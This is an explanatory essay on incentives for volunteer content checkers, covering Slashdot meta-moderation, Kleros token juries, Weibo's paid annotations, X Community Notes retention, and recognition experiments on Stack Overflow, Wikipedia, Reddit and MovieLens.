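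The method may also reward people who do no work. If a rater marks every note "helpful" without reading it, the leniency term explains most of those ratings, so the residuals reflect only how much notes differ in helpfulness. If the standard deviation of that difference is 0.2, the variance is 0.04. A careful reader who finds seven out of ten similar-looking notes helpful and rejects the other three has a variance of about 0.21, so the careless rater would count about five times as much. Lazy checkers in the committee could gain by following an easy cue such as capital letters, and here they could gain by giving every note the same rating.

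### Reviewing the moderators on Slashdot

Slashdot had users judge its moderators' decisions directly instead of comparing them with a comment's final score. The site gave small numbers of moderation points to a changing set of users, who spent them on raising or lowering the scores of comments. Other users then marked each decision in a random batch of about ten as fair or unfair, which the site called meta-moderation. Moderators whose decisions were often marked unfair were less likely to receive points again. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, cites this system as a working example of reputation that goes beyond counting votes.

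Because reviewers looked at the decision itself, a moderator who scored a comment differently from everyone else could still earn a "fair". The random selection also made it hard for friends to vouch for one another. Cliff Lampe and Paul Resnick analysed the site's records in a 2004 paper and found that users generally considered the moderation fair. However, another moderator later corrected the score in the opposite direction for only about half of the decisions that reviewers called unfair.

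Reviewing ratings brings back the second-order free-rider problem, because a reviewer can click "fair" ten times without reading anything. Reviewing took little effort on Slashdot because comments were short and a reader could judge their tone or relevance at a glance. On X, properly reviewing a rating could mean reading the same medical study as the rater.

According to Prost, a Stack Overflow user who votes down an answer loses one reputation point. This discourages careless voting, and because the penalty doesn't depend on any review or on whether others agree, it doesn't encourage anyone to guess the majority's view. However, it also discourages justified criticism.

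### Juries that stake money

A token court puts a juror's money at risk. In Kleros, an example that runs on a blockchain, people deposit tokens to become eligible as jurors, and a random draw that favours larger deposits selects a jury for each dispute. Jurors who vote against the majority lose part of their deposit to those who voted with it, who also earn a fee.

Suppose three jurors decide whether a post should stay up. Each risks 10 units, and each juror in the majority receives a fee of 5 plus an equal share of any lost stake. One juror's payoffs are then:

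| The other two jurors | Juror votes "remove" | Juror votes "keep" |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote "remove" | +5 | −10 |
| One votes each way | +10 | +10 |
| Both vote "keep" | −10 | +5 |

The table doesn't include whether the post breaks the rules, so jurors have a reason to find out only because they expect the others to do so. If the other two read the case and each is right nine times in ten, a correct vote earns 5.75 units on average and an incorrect one loses 6.25 on average. A juror who also reads earns 4.55 on average, while one who tosses a coin loses 0.25. Reading is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than 4.8 units of effort.

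The reward for reading shrinks if one answer is usually right. If four posts in five should stay up, a juror who always votes "keep" without reading earns 3.35, so reading adds only 1.2. Token courts have an advantage here over schemes that check posts at random, because someone must pay to bring each dispute. Few people pay to dispute an obvious case, so the verdict is harder to guess.

In the same table, if every juror expects the others to vote "keep", voting "keep" is the best choice whatever the evidence. Anyone who can change what jurors expect of one another, by coordinating them or by offering to cover their losses, can therefore produce a false verdict, and this may cost little if jurors believe the offer. A holder of many tokens can also fill several seats on a jury. The usual defence is an appeal to a larger jury, which makes corruption more expensive but also requires more people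 to examine the case.

A token-curated registry uses similar stakes to maintain a list, such as a list of trustworthy websites. An applicant deposits tokens to join the list, and anyone who thinks the entry doesn't belong can challenge it by depositing the same amount. Token holders or a jury then vote, and the loser's deposit is split between the winner and those who voted for the winning side.

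Challengers earn money only by finding bad entries, so they would stop checking if all applicants were honest, as in the forum that pays only for violations. Designers of these registries hope that token holders will also check, because a reliable list makes their tokens more valuable. But a holder with 1% of the tokens does all the work of a check and receives only 1% of that gain, so holders again have an incentive to free ride.

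On Steemit, a social network that pays users in its own cryptocurrency, money can also buy influence, because a vote counts for more if the voter holds a larger stake. Prost cites an analysis of four years of Steemit data that found a significant number of automated accounts voting posts down.

Prost's own design, MagMell, is meant to rank scientific papers without a publisher. Reviewers stake reputation, which they cannot buy or transfer, and the system destroys what they lose instead of giving it to the winners. It also waits for later evidence before settling a dispute. Prost has tested it only in simulations, where false accounts and groups of colluding users lost rank unless their activity was slight. But the system could rarely settle a criticism, because the evidence it needed was seldom available.

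## Paying and recognising volunteer checkers

Jurors in token courts can lose money for careless votes, and Weibo users can earn money for good corrections. In other online communities, researchers have tested cheaper incentives for volunteers, such as upvotes, awards and messages comparing them with other members. None of those experiments rewarded people for checking posts, so they are only indirect evidence about moderation.

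### Weibo's payments

On 7 May 2025, Weibo began offering CNY 5 to 50 (about $0.70 to $7) for each annotation that its reviewers approve. The amount depends on how misleading the post is, how far it has spread, how promptly the annotation came and how much it helps readers. If a harmful post earned advertising revenue, Weibo can give all of it to the person who corrected the post. Only the first approved annotation on a post earns anything, and each account can earn from at most three annotations a day.

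Reviewers judge each annotation before Weibo pays, so a user who skips the check is unlikely to earn much. Paying only the first author also discourages people from repeating one another's work. But anyone who finishes second earns nothing, and the payment doesn't rise with the time a check takes. Both rules encourage users to choose posts they can refute quickly. As in the token scheme, a user who checks a post and finds nothing wrong earns nothing.

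To measure the effect, Lin and colleagues collected public Weibo posts that carried the Annotations hashtag or similar markers, and compared the 90 days before the payments began with the 90 days after. Activity was already growing before the payments, so a plain comparison would have overstated their effect. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model to the first 90 days, allowing for the trend, the day of the week and the tendency of one busy day to follow another, and used it to project activity over the next 90 days without payments.

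| Daily average | Before payments | Projected without payments | Actual with payments | Actual compared with projected (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active contributors | 12.4 | 22.1 | 37.7 | +70.9% (+34.9% to +118.2%) |
| Annotations written | 17.0 | 32.0 | 76.6 | +139.5% (+84.5% to +220.4%) |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 3.27 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 0.00 (−0.24 to +0.24) |
| Annotations on display | 2.3 | 6.6 | 5.5 | −16.5% (−38.0% to +18.6%) |

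The rise in participation is the firmest result, and it also appears with windows of 60 and 120 days. When Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the payments had begun on each of 19 earlier dates, none of those dates gave as large a jump in annotations or active contributors. Each active contributor also wrote more, about 2.0 annotations a day instead of 1.4. But the number of contributors rose at once and then gradually fell over the following weeks.

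After the payments began, Weibo displayed 5.5 annotations a day, up from 2.3. That is fewer than the model projected, but the interval for the difference runs from a large fall to a moderate rise, so the payments may not have affected the number displayed. Contributors wrote more than four times as many annotations as before, and the share displayed fell from about 14% to 7%.

Each annotation also drew less attention. Lin and colleagues added up likes, comments and reposts on a logarithmic scale. The average fell from 1.73 to 1.28, while the model projected 2.73. Converted back to counts, a typical annotation went from about five reactions to three, while the projected figure was fourteen.

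These shortfalls depend heavily on the projection, which assumes that the growth of early 2025 would have continued for another three months. Under that assumption, the number of displayed annotations would have nearly tripled, and the number of reactions to each one would have tripled. If growth was about to slow anyway, the payments did more for participation than the table suggests, and the shortfall in display may not exist.

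### What the Weibo data leave out

Weibo said in its announcement that it received about 200 annotations a day. Lin and colleagues collected only 17 a day for the months before, because they could find annotations only through public markers. If the payments also encouraged people to use the hashtag, part of the measured rise comes from people labelling more of their annotations.

Lin and colleagues recorded whether an annotation was on display when they collected it, which could be long after it was written. By then they could no longer open the original post for 34.7% of the annotations in the full collection, which runs from August 2023 to July 2026. Some users may have deleted their posts because of the correction, and those successful annotations would count as not displayed. The researchers also had no records of Weibo's reviews, its payments or how many people saw each annotation.

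A small AI model, Qwen3-4B, scored the quality of the annotations. Its scores matched those of human judges on 83% of 150 test annotations, but most of the human scores were high, and the model did much worse on the rare low ones. It could therefore miss an increase in poor annotations. The study also had no comparison group of users whom Weibo did not offer to pay, so anything else that changed in May 2025 could have contributed to the results.

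### Why more annotations may not mean more corrections

Lin and colleagues also interviewed 15 contributors and read 291 public posts about how the system works. They infer four bottlenecks, which they call participation, review, reach and protection.

Participation is limited because people join more easily than they stay. Of the 9,917 accounts in the full collection, 78.7% appear only once, while the most active tenth wrote 76.2% of the annotations, compared with 58% for Community Notes. One interviewee estimated that annotating someone else's post took three to five times as long as writing an ordinary post.

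The average return on that work is small. Of the annotations whose original posts Lin and colleagues could still open, 12.6% were on display. If the chance of approval is similar, a submission earns CNY 0.60 to CNY 6.30 on average. The true chance is probably somewhat higher, since Weibo may have approved some annotations that later disappeared.

Contributors also found review hard to predict. One said some annotations passed within four or five minutes while others waited much longer, and another compared submitting one to buying a lottery ticket. A contributor with dedicated customer support learned why an annotation had failed and chose different posts afterwards. Most contributors had no such help, so they learned little from a failure about where to direct their effort next.

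The study has no data on the reviewers' workload. If Weibo's staff can examine only so many annotations a day, paying for more submissions mainly lengthens their queue. That would explain why the number of annotations displayed grew so much less than the number written, but so would many duplicate or poor submissions. Some users complained publicly about copied annotations and competition for the reward.

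Approval doesn't guarantee readers. More than half of all annotations had no likes, comments or reposts, and better annotations got only slightly more reactions than worse ones. One contributor relied on an existing fan community for the first likes that helped an annotation spread.

The protection bottleneck affects people whose corrections do reach an audience. One interviewee received thousands of hostile comments from people who first asked politely for the annotation to be taken down and then turned to insults. Among annotations with at least two comments, an average of 9.0% of comments were toxic when three or fewer people had reacted, compared with 62.9% when 256 or more had. Some of this abuse was probably aimed at the original author or at other commenters. Even so, contributors who expect it have to weigh it when deciding whether to check content, and it falls most heavily on those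 whose work is most useful.

Annotations can be a form of harassment. In the public discussions, users described rival camps repeatedly annotating one another's posts, and some worried that payment would encourage this. Weibo's rules allow it to suspend people who abuse the system, and the author of an annotated post can appeal.

### Who keeps writing Community Notes

The most obvious reward for X's unpaid contributors when they write a note is seeing it appear under a post. In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) studied whether that reward keeps people writing. An updated version of the study covers all 2.75 million notes up to June 2026.

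The programme had fewer than 1,000 authors a month for most of its first two years. The number passed 20,000 by the end of 2023 and levelled off at around 40,000 in the second half of 2024, when X was admitting users worldwide. Including raters, about 605,000 people are active each month. Since the start of 2024, the top 7.5% of authors have written half of the helpful notes.

Note authors are leaving sooner than they used to. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 34% of those who started in the first half of 2024 and 31% of those who started in the second half. While X was opening the programme to new countries, newcomers more than replaced those who left. Now that everyone is eligible, the programme depends more on keeping its existing authors.

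Only about one in ten notes is displayed, and that share has been falling since May 2024, so a new author's first note usually isn't shown. This could be why retention is falling, but the mix of people joining may also have changed. Those who signed up early, when few had heard of the programme, were probably keener than those who came later.

### Does publishing a first note bring its author back?

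Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues used regression discontinuity to test whether having a first note published makes its author more likely to write again. Simply comparing authors whose first note appeared with those whose note didn't would be misleading, because people who write better notes may also be more committed. X displays a note if its helpfulness score reaches 0.40, so the method compares authors just above and just below that score. An author whose note scored 0.42 is probably much like one whose note scored 0.38, since a few chance ratings could have put either on the other side of the line. If authors just above the line are more likely to write again, publication is the likely reason.

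The study recalculated the scores with X's public code and looked at authors who wrote their first note between January 2024 and June 2026. About 10,000 of these first notes had scores close enough to 0.40 to use. The study left out notes within 0.01 of that threshold, because X keeps showing a displayed note if its score falls to 0.39.

Some notes that finished below the 0.40 cutoff had been displayed for a while, because scores change as ratings arrive. Before adjusting for this, the chance of writing again was about 5 percentage points higher just above the cutoff than just below it. After adjusting, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues estimate that publication raised the chance of a second note by 9.6 points, which would take it from about 69% just below the cutoff to about 79%.

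The 95% interval around that estimate runs from −3.3 to +23.5 points, so publication may do nothing for retention or may be one of the strongest incentives X has. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues suggest that a first publication is not a significant factor in whether people continue, but the interval is too wide to support so strong a conclusion. The estimate also applies only to first notes near the publication threshold, and does not measure how an author reacts when a tenth note in a row goes unpublished.

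During a short outage in May 2025, X showed no notes at all, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. This suggests that many people take part only while notes are visible, although some may have stopped because they saw no notes to remind them of the programme. Those who continued may not have noticed the outage.

Both pieces of evidence concern people who write notes. Raters, whose work is now in shorter supply, have no comparable moment of success.

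### An upvote on a question

The largest recent experiment on recognition ran on Stack Overflow from June to October 2022. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) gave one or two anonymous upvotes to some new questions and left others alone. They then tracked whether the 22,856 users, each with one question in the study, came back.

Within four weeks, 28.8% of the users with an extra upvote had asked another question, compared with 27.1% of the rest, a relative increase of 6.3%. The extra upvote also raised the share who answered somebody else's question from 16.3% to 18.4%, a larger relative increase of 12.9%. A second upvote had no detectable additional effect. After twelve weeks the effect on asking had disappeared, but users with an extra upvote were still 6.4% more likely to have answered a question.

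An upvote pleases the person who receives it, adds ten reputation points (a 67% increase for the median user in the study) and moves the question up the site's rankings, so more people see it and somebody is more likely to answer. Wachs and colleagues estimate that getting an answer explains at most a fifth of the upvote's effect on asking questions but perhaps two thirds of its effect on answering them. Users who had received help seem to have become more willing to give it. A site might get a similar effect by telling people what came of the posts they reported, which most platforms do poorly, but this experiment did not involve reporting.

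Almost a third of the questions dropped out of the sample, mostly because someone had deleted them, and more of the lost questions came from the group without extra upvotes. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about the missing users, the separate effects on asking and answering could be zero, but the effect of a single upvote remains positive.

Recognition for an answer seems to work in a similar way. Jiang (2025), in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, ran an experiment with 12,182 people, based on the theory that people contribute to gain reputation and unlock site features. According to Wachs and colleagues, upvotes on the answers of already active users led them to write 15% more answers but no more questions.

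### Awards on Wikipedia and Reddit

An award can also work when it has no practical value. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, studied newcomers to the German-language Wikipedia, who were leaving in large numbers. Every month from September 2012 to July 2013, Gallus removed vandals and advertisers from the list of new editors and picked 150 of the rest at random. Each received a small picture on their discussion page, called an "Edelweiss with Star", and a mention on a public list of winners. The award's page named the experienced editors who had helped set it up, but did not state that winners were chosen at random.

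In the following month, 42% of the winners edited Wikipedia again, compared with 35% of the others, a relative increase of 20%. The study included 4,007 newcomers, and the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The difference later shrank to about three percentage points but lasted a year.

The award also drew newcomers into the less visible work of running Wikipedia. The share who wrote on discussion pages rose from 13% to 19%, and the share who worked on policies and administration from 6% to 8%. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to moderation. Gallus suggests that winners began to think of themselves as members of the community, and adds that awards lose value if a site hands out too many.

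A similar experiment on Reddit failed. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave fairly inexperienced users a $1 award with a short message between April 2025 and January 2026. The message came from either an apparent person or an account that called itself a bot. It praised the user's reasoning, empathy or integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. Including a group that received nothing, there were nine groups of about 270 people each.

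None of the awards significantly increased how much people posted over the next twelve hours. Users who won a bot's lottery posted less than those who received nothing, but this difference may be due to chance because the experiment tested eight kinds of award. The smallest p-value for the lottery award was 0.009, which is above the threshold of about 0.006 set by the usual correction for eight comparisons.

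The results may differ because Wikipedia's award came from named members of a community the winner might wish to join, while Reddit's came from a stranger or a machine. An earlier Reddit experiment, with about three times as many people, found that awards increased posting, but Reddit replaced its award system between the two experiments. Oda and colleagues suspect that the new version, which is more commercial, has made awards less meaningful. They also note that their groups may have been too small to detect a weak effect.

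### Telling people how much others do

A site can also show users how much other people contribute. *Social Comparisons and Contributions to Online Communities* (Chen, Harper and colleagues, 2009) tested this on MovieLens, a website that recommends films from its users' ratings. Rating films there resembles checking posts, because each rating improves the recommendations for everyone and the most useful ratings take more effort. A rating for an obscure film helps others more than one for a well-known film that already has plenty, but it takes longer because the user first has to find an obscure film they have seen.

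In 2005 the researchers sent an email newsletter to 398 volunteers. Some learned how many films they had rated compared with the median user who had joined around the same time. Others received only facts about their own ratings. In the next month, users who learned they were below the median rated 530% more films than before, and those who learned they were above it rated 62% fewer.

A moderator who copied this idea could easily lose more checks than they gained. Suppose that 50 members of a forum do one check a month each and another 50 do ten. If the same percentages applied, the first group would go from 50 checks to 315 and the second from 500 to 190, so the total would fall from 550 to 505. At those percentages, the message lowers the total whenever the busier half does more than about eight and a half times as many checks as the other half. A site where a few people do most of the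 checking should send it only to people below the median.

The volunteers in the study had rated more films than typical users, so the results apply to people who are already fairly active. Chen and colleagues also tested a message that compared each person's benefit from the site, minus their effort, with the average. Those who learned that they benefited more than average mostly turned to activities that help others. That message might suit busy checkers better, because it gives them a reason to do more.

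### Does payment drive out goodwill?

Economists have long suspected that paying volunteers can make them do less, an effect called *crowding out*. People who check posts out of duty, or because they like to be seen as generous, may feel that a small payment turns a good deed into a badly paid job. Gallus cites work by Gneezy and Rustichini in which small cash rewards were often worse than none.

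Suppose a check takes a volunteer 3 units of effort. A cleaner site is worth 1 unit to them and their sense of duty is worth 2.5, so they do the check. If the site then offers pay worth 0.5 units and this reduces their sense of duty to 1, an effect called crowding out, the check is worth only 2.5 units in total and they stop. A payment of 2.5 units would bring them back and also attract people who feel no duty. Crowding out is therefore mainly an argument against small payments.

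*Motivation of User-Generated Content Contribution* reports that total contributions to an online product review community fell after the site began to pay for reviews. Members with few friends on the site wrote 1,400% more reviews, while those with many wrote 90% fewer. A likely reason is that well-connected members wrote partly to help or impress their friends, who might trust a paid review less.

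The Weibo result doesn't rule out crowding out, even though people wrote far more annotations after the payments began. Lin and colleagues report only totals, and the review site shows that a total can combine many new contributors with a decline in contributions from established members. In the Weibo sample, the number of contributors on an average day who had written an annotation before rose from about 6 to 21. That includes people who first joined for the money, so it doesn't show whether the original volunteers stayed.

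Payments also put less volunteer work at risk on Weibo than they would on X. Before the payments, the sample contained only about a dozen active contributors a day, and the newcomers would have more than replaced them even if they had all left. X has hundreds of thousands of unpaid note raters. A small payment might put off many of them, and X would have to attract at least as many new raters to make up for the loss.

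Lin and colleagues' interviews with Weibo contributors fit a milder view, in which money adds to other motives. Contributors spoke of earning pocket money, but also of wanting to help people judge disputed claims or to keep up a public image. But the interviews took place in November and December 2025, six months after the payments started, so volunteers who had quit over the payments were unlikely to take part.

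Crowding out might also lower the quality of the work. Qiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating the Adverse Effect of Monetary Incentives on Voluntary Contributions Online*, warn that small payments can make people contribute worse material. On Weibo, quality stayed at the level the model projected, perhaps because writers knew that reviewers would read their annotations before paying. But the interval is consistent with a fall of about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, and the scoring model was weak at recognising poor work.

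Capping payments may discourage people from contributing beyond the cap. *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people received a private reward for donating up to a fixed amount. Those who had already been giving more than that amount cut their donations by 13%. Weibo's keenest contributors could similarly take its limit of three paid annotations a day to mean that three is enough. Lin and colleagues' figures do not follow individual contributors from before the payments to after, so they cannot show whether this happened.

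The damage may also appear only when payments end. Gallus notes that in some long-running experiments on charitable giving and conservation, the benefit of an incentive disappeared or reversed after the incentive stopped. Weibo's payments continued throughout the 90 days that Lin and colleagues compared with the projection, so their study cannot test whether people would keep writing annotations without payment.
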